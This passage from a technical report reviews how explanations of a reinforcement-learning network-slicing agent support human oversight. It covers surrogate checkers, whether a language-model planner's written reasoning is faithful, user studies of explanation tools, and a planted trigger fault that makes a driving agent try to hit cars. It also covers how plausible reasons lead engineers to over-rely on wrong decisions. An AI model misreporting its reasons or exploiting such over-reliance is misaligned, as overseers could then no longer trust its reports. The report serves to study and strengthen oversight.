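Engineers could also build a checker from a surrogate of the agent and raise an alarm whenever the two choose different actions. At one decision a second, a surrogate with 97 percent fidelity would raise 2,592 false alarms a day through its own errors. The checker would also miss any fault the surrogate had learned from the agent. If the agent takes blocks from broadband whenever a counter fails, and the surrogate learned to do the same, they will agree and raise no alarm. Imperfect fidelity also limits proofs. An engineer can prove that a tree never gives the low-latency slice fewer than nine blocks, but the neural network might still do so in a state where the tree doesn't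 match it.

### A language model's own reasons

A planner that is itself a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts, which gives the operator an explanation without extra software. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) calls such text behaviourally faithful if it fits what an observer can see, and mechanistically faithful if the reasoning is part of what causes the action. An auditor who wants to know what caused an action needs mechanistic faithfulness, which consistent text alone can't establish. If a planner writes "broadband demand is falling" and then moves six blocks, someone would have to change that sentence to "broadband demand is rising" and check whether the planner still moves them. The paper notes that establishing mechanistic faithfulness requires controlled changes of this kind, and that training a model on them directly is generally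 impractical. There is little evidence about planners so far. The low scores that Kim and colleagues found are for language models that describe another program, so they show that fluent text can be wrong but not how often a planner misreports its own reasons. For now, an auditor should treat a planner's written reasoning as a claim that needs testing.

### What each kind of evidence can support

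Audit evidence can give an auditor a lead on where to look, corroborate a conclusion that other evidence already supports, or prove a claim, though usually a narrow one.

| Evidence | What it can support | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores, saliency maps and attention weights | A lead to the inputs that may matter | Whether changing those inputs changes the action |
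| Text written by a language model | A lead | Each claim, by testing it on the policy or planner |
| Graph of past behaviour | A lead to causes, and corroboration of what the agent usually does | Whether similar states had similar traffic |
| Forecasts and values for each objective | Corroboration of what the agent expected or what was likely to follow | Whether earlier forecasts matched the results |
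| Surrogate tree or rules | Corroboration in the kinds of state where someone has tested them | Fidelity by state and by cost of error |
| Rerun of the archived policy with a changed input | Proof of how that version responds in that state | Whether the stored inputs and the policy are genuine |
| Readable rules that run the network directly | Proof of which action the rules select for given inputs | How software calculates the inputs, and whether a shield changes the action |

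The 14:05 decision shows how an auditor might use attribution scores and a rerun together. Suppose scores from other records suggest that the broadband packet counter strongly influences the split. The auditor can test this by taking the stored readings from 14:05, setting the counter to zero, and running them through the archived autoencoder and policy. If the probability of 30/15/5 rises from 0.31 to 0.80, the auditor has shown that this version of the agent responds to a failed counter in this state.

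Running the same test on 1,000 busy evening states would show how widespread the fault is. If the probability rose sharply in 400 of them, the operator would have good reason to withdraw the agent or fix how it handles missing counts. If it rose in none, the fault would probably be rare on busy evenings, but the auditor still couldn't rule it out in untested states.

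## Do explanations make people better overseers?

To learn whether explanations improve oversight, researchers have to test the people who use them as well as the explanation methods. An auditor with a week can rerun the archived policy and discover that the agent misreads a failed counter, but a shift engineer with the same explanation and five minutes might not find the problem.

For the slicing agent, a better overseer would do these things more often or sooner:

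- **Predict.** Given a growing low-latency queue, say whether the agent will move blocks.
- **Find faults.** Notice that the agent takes blocks from broadband whenever a counter fails.
- **Override.** Return the cell to a fixed split when the agent is wrong, and leave it alone when it is right.

Many studies also ask whether people trust the agent or find its explanations satisfying. These ratings are easy to collect, but an explanation that makes an engineer trust a faulty agent more also makes that engineer a worse overseer.

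### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game and the score. The others also saw saliency maps showing what influenced the agent, bars that split its expected future reward into six types, or both.

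At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Based on the published statistics, the explanations account for about 12 percent of the variation in scores across those two groups.

Participants also predicted each attack before they saw it. No group became more accurate over the 14 decisions. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three decision points, accuracy was highest among people with no explanations and lowest among those with both.

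Too much information seems to be part of the reason. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier review of 25 papers also found that explanations gave people too much information, and that researchers had done little testing. Anderson and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand, because at four decision points at least three quarters of the people without an explanation predicted correctly.

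The most relevant result for an audit concerns a fault the researchers hadn't planted. The agent expected large penalties for damaging friendly objects, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these values during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random to explore, and it kept them after the random attacks stopped. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen the reward bars. If the four groups were about equal in size, that is roughly one in eight of the people who saw the bars. The bars made the fault visible, but an operator who relied on one engineer would probably have missed it.

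### Explanations from a causal model

A causal model is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities affect which others. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, attach an action to each arrow. For the slicing agent, the action "move six blocks" might label an arrow to the low-latency slice's share. Further arrows would lead from that share to the slice's queue, and from the queue to the reward. A person draws the arrows, and software estimates the strength of each effect from the agent's experience.

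To answer a "why" question, the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward and reports the start and end of the chain. To answer a "why not" question, it compares the chains for the two actions. In the paper's example from the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent built supply depots instead of barracks because it needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings later.

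The researchers recruited 120 people online and divided them equally among four kinds of explanation. After watching five clips and asking questions about them, the participants predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 10.90 | 5.5 |
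| Causal model with more detail | 10.20 | 5.1 |
| Variables the action is likely to affect | 8.97 | 4.5 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.2 |

People given the simpler causal explanations predicted the agent's actions significantly better than people given no explanation (p = 0.006) or the list of variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version wasn't significantly better than either. Even with the simpler explanations, people failed to predict almost one action in three. They found these explanations more satisfying than the list of variables, but their trust in the agent didn't differ significantly from that of the other groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player, in which case people were right not to trust it more.

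An operator would need someone to draw the causal diagram for its network, and explanations would omit any cause that person left out. A newer method learns the diagram's arrows from data, although experts still choose the quantities they connect. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tested this method with eight experienced players of strategy games. All eight predictions made with the causal diagram were correct, compared with four of eight made with SHAP scores and access to earlier states.

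This agrees with the earlier result, but it is weak evidence. If each expert answered one question each way, only four of them did better with the diagram, and four results would all favor the same method by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. The experts gave the diagrams trust ratings above 4 out of 5, but the published ratings don't include SHAP, so they can't show that the diagrams increased trust. One expert was puzzled by two units that each had a negative effect on the other until the experimenter explained that this was a trade-off, but an engineer on a night shift may have nobody to ask.

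### Clips of the moments that matter

Nobody can watch 345,000 decisions a day. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) presents a program that picks a few short clips from long simulated runs. It ranks states by the same measure that VIPER uses to train decision trees, so it picks the moments when a wrong action would most reduce the agent's expected reward. Each clip also includes the states just before and after, so that viewers can follow what is happening.

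In the first experiment, 40 people compared Pac-Man agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and chose which one should play for them. They saw five clips of each agent, selected by HIGHLIGHTS, picked at random, or taken from the start of play. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with opening clips. For example, if 60 percent of people chose correctly with random clips, about 78 percent would do so with HIGHLIGHTS.

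In one comparison, the opening clips misled many people into preferring the worst agent, because the best one seemed to take more risks early in the game. An operator who judges the slicing agent by its first hour on a new site could make the same mistake.

A second experiment with 48 people confirmed the advantage over random clips. In the same experiment, a version that avoids showing several similar moments raised the odds of a correct choice fourfold for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart.

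People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir think this is because viewers don't know what the clips leave out.

HIGHLIGHTS would be hard to use on the slicing agent for the same reasons as VIPER. It also relies on the agent's own ratings of which moments matter. When the broadband packet counter fails, the slice may appear idle and the agent may rate the moment as unimportant, so HIGHLIGHTS might never show the clip that would reveal the fault.

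Later work offers other kinds of summary. *I Don't Think So* (2021) summarises moments where two agents would act differently, which would suit an engineer deciding whether to replace the current policy with a retrained one. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model wrote a summary of an agent's behaviour from descriptions of 50 runs. Participants preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS clips and were at least as good at identifying agents from it. Reading a summary is quicker than watching a set of clips, but a clip shows something the agent actually did.

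### Searching for a planted fault

In a study closer to an auditor's job, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built *ASQ-IT*, a tool that lets people search for clips by choosing conditions from menus, such as a car that starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. They planted a fault in a driving agent. The agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car beside it in a particular position, and then tried to hit other cars.

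Thirteen graduate students with some training in AI watched two clips of the fault and suggested what might trigger it. Eight then tested their ideas with the search tool, and the other five used clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS.

| Tool | Exact trigger among first ideas | Exact trigger as final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool (8 people) | 2 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) | 4 | 1 |

The groups are too small for a statistical test, and one of the researchers sat with every participant. But a plausible reason for the difference is that people with the search tool could ask for cases that would disprove an idea, while the others had to watch whatever came next. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users gave up the correct answer for a more general one that was only partly right.

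An engineer could use the same approach on the slicing agent by searching for moments when the broadband packet count was zero but the bitrate was not. However, the researchers had told the students that a fault existed and what it looked like, and this engineer wouldn't have that advantage. The whole session also took about 45 minutes, which is reasonable for an investigation but too long for a live alarm.

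### When a reason makes a wrong decision easier to accept

Suppose the slicing agent moves six blocks, and the shift engineer reads an explanation that the low-latency queue was growing. The queue was growing, but the broadband counter had also failed, and the agent would have left the split alone if the counter had been working. An engineer who would have questioned a bare log entry may stop investigating after reading a sensible reason. Accepting an automated decision that one should have rejected is called over-reliance.

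Average accuracy can hide an increase in the number of wrong decisions an engineer accepts. Suppose an engineer reviews 100 decisions, 90 right and 10 wrong, and explanations make the engineer more likely to accept both kinds. Average accuracy can still rise, because the engineer may accept more additional right decisions than wrong ones.

| | Log alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 81 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
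| Wrong decisions rejected | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct judgements overall | 85 | 90 |

The engineer's overall accuracy rises from 85 to 90 percent, but the engineer also misses eight wrong decisions instead of six. Any test of explanations therefore has to report accuracy on right and wrong decisions separately.

None of the experiments described so far measured how often people accepted wrong actions with and without a reason. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning (2019)* describes an earlier study that comes closest. Participants saw critical moments from two Pong agents, one trained for much longer than the other, and said whether they trusted each agent and when they would take control from it. A shift engineer faces a similar choice, but the participants saw examples of play rather than reasons for single decisions.

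In the search-tool study, one participant who had found only part of the trigger became more confident after using the tool. Amitai and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that fits what one already believes.

Amitai and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and others as evidence that people rely less blindly on AI when they can interact with it and explore. Their own experiments didn't measure over-reliance, so it's unclear whether a search tool would protect a shift engineer from it.

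Another possible remedy is to ask engineers for their own judgement before showing them the explanation. The strategy-game study shows that this is practical, since participants had to predict the agent's target and give a reason before they saw the action or the explanation. But every group did this, so the study can't show whether it helped.

The extra step would also add 20 minutes to a shift if an engineer handles 40 alarms and spends 30 seconds on each judgement. Some engineers would probably start typing anything to get past the question. An operator could limit the step to decisions with unusual readings or a very unlikely action, where wrongly accepting the decision would matter most.

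### From games to an operations centre

The participants in these experiments were students, online workers and game players, not network engineers or operations-centre staff. Network researchers have mostly evaluated the explanations themselves. Duttagupta and colleagues judged the clarity of SymbXRL's symbolic explanations through their own qualitative analysis. In the slice-admission chatbot study, technical experts counted invented statements, which checks the text's accuracy but not whether it would help a reader make a better decision.

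Some of the findings should carry over from students to radio engineers. Engineers can also be overwhelmed by too many charts, and they also need a way to look for evidence against a first guess. Both problems come from limited time and attention, and expertise only partly removes them.

The size of any benefit is much harder to generalize to network engineers. They know what a normal queue looks like, so they may gain less from an explanation than a beginner would, or they may gain more because they can tell when a reason makes no sense. The StarCraft study found no correlation between participants' experience with the game and their prediction scores, but its scenario differed from the standard game, so that experience may not have helped much.

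Working conditions differ even more. The strategy-game players had eight minutes for one decision, and the slicing agent makes 1,920 decisions in that time. The players had nothing else to do, while a shift engineer has other alarms to handle and knows that most of them are harmless. After 200 harmless alarms, an engineer is likely to read the next explanation less carefully than a student promised a bonus for each correct answer.

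### A trial with network engineers

An operator could run a useful trial on recorded data without any risk to its customers. The researchers would replay real alarms from the slicing agent's cells and add cases from a simulator in which they had planted a fault. Someone other than the explanation's vendor should choose the faults, which might include these:

| Planted fault | What the engineer sees in the log | What a good explanation would add |
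|---|---|---|
| Broadband packet counter stuck at zero | Broadband loses blocks | The counter strongly influenced the action |
| Low-latency weight set ten times too high | Broadband loses blocks whenever a short queue forms | The low-latency part of the reward outweighs everything else |
| A useful split missing from the permitted actions | The agent keeps switching between two poor splits | The obvious alternative wasn't available |
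| Policy trained on another cell's traffic | Blocks move and no burst follows | The agent expected a burst |

Each engineer would judge 20 cases from the log alone and 20 from the log with an explanation, with three minutes for each case. Six cases in each set would contain a fault. Half the engineers would start with the explanations, to control for practice. The researchers would also vary which set came with explanations, in case one set was easier. For each case, the engineer would choose whether to leave the agent running, override it or return to the fixed split, and say what, if anything, was wrong.

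The main results would be the share of faults engineers found and how long they took. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, since an engineer who overrides the agent every time would catch every fault.

If explanations raised the detection rate from 50 to 70 percent, the trial would need about 93 faulty cases in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. This standard calculation assumes that judgements are independent, but several judgements by one person are not, so the trial needs more cases than that. Twenty-four engineers would provide 144 in each condition, which leaves a reasonable margin.

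To measure over-reliance, the researchers could give another group of engineers plausible but wrong explanations, and compare the number of faults they miss with the number missed by engineers who have only the log. A further group could record their own judgement before seeing the explanation. The operator would then know whether that step helps engineers catch enough extra faults to justify the time it takes.

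Faults would still be far more common in this trial than on a real shift, so the detection rates would probably be too high. The operator could then spend a few weeks planting occasional cases, without warning, in a copy of the alarm display that is clearly separated from the live network's controls. The initial trial would take each of the 24 engineers about two and a half hours, including training, or 60 hours in total.
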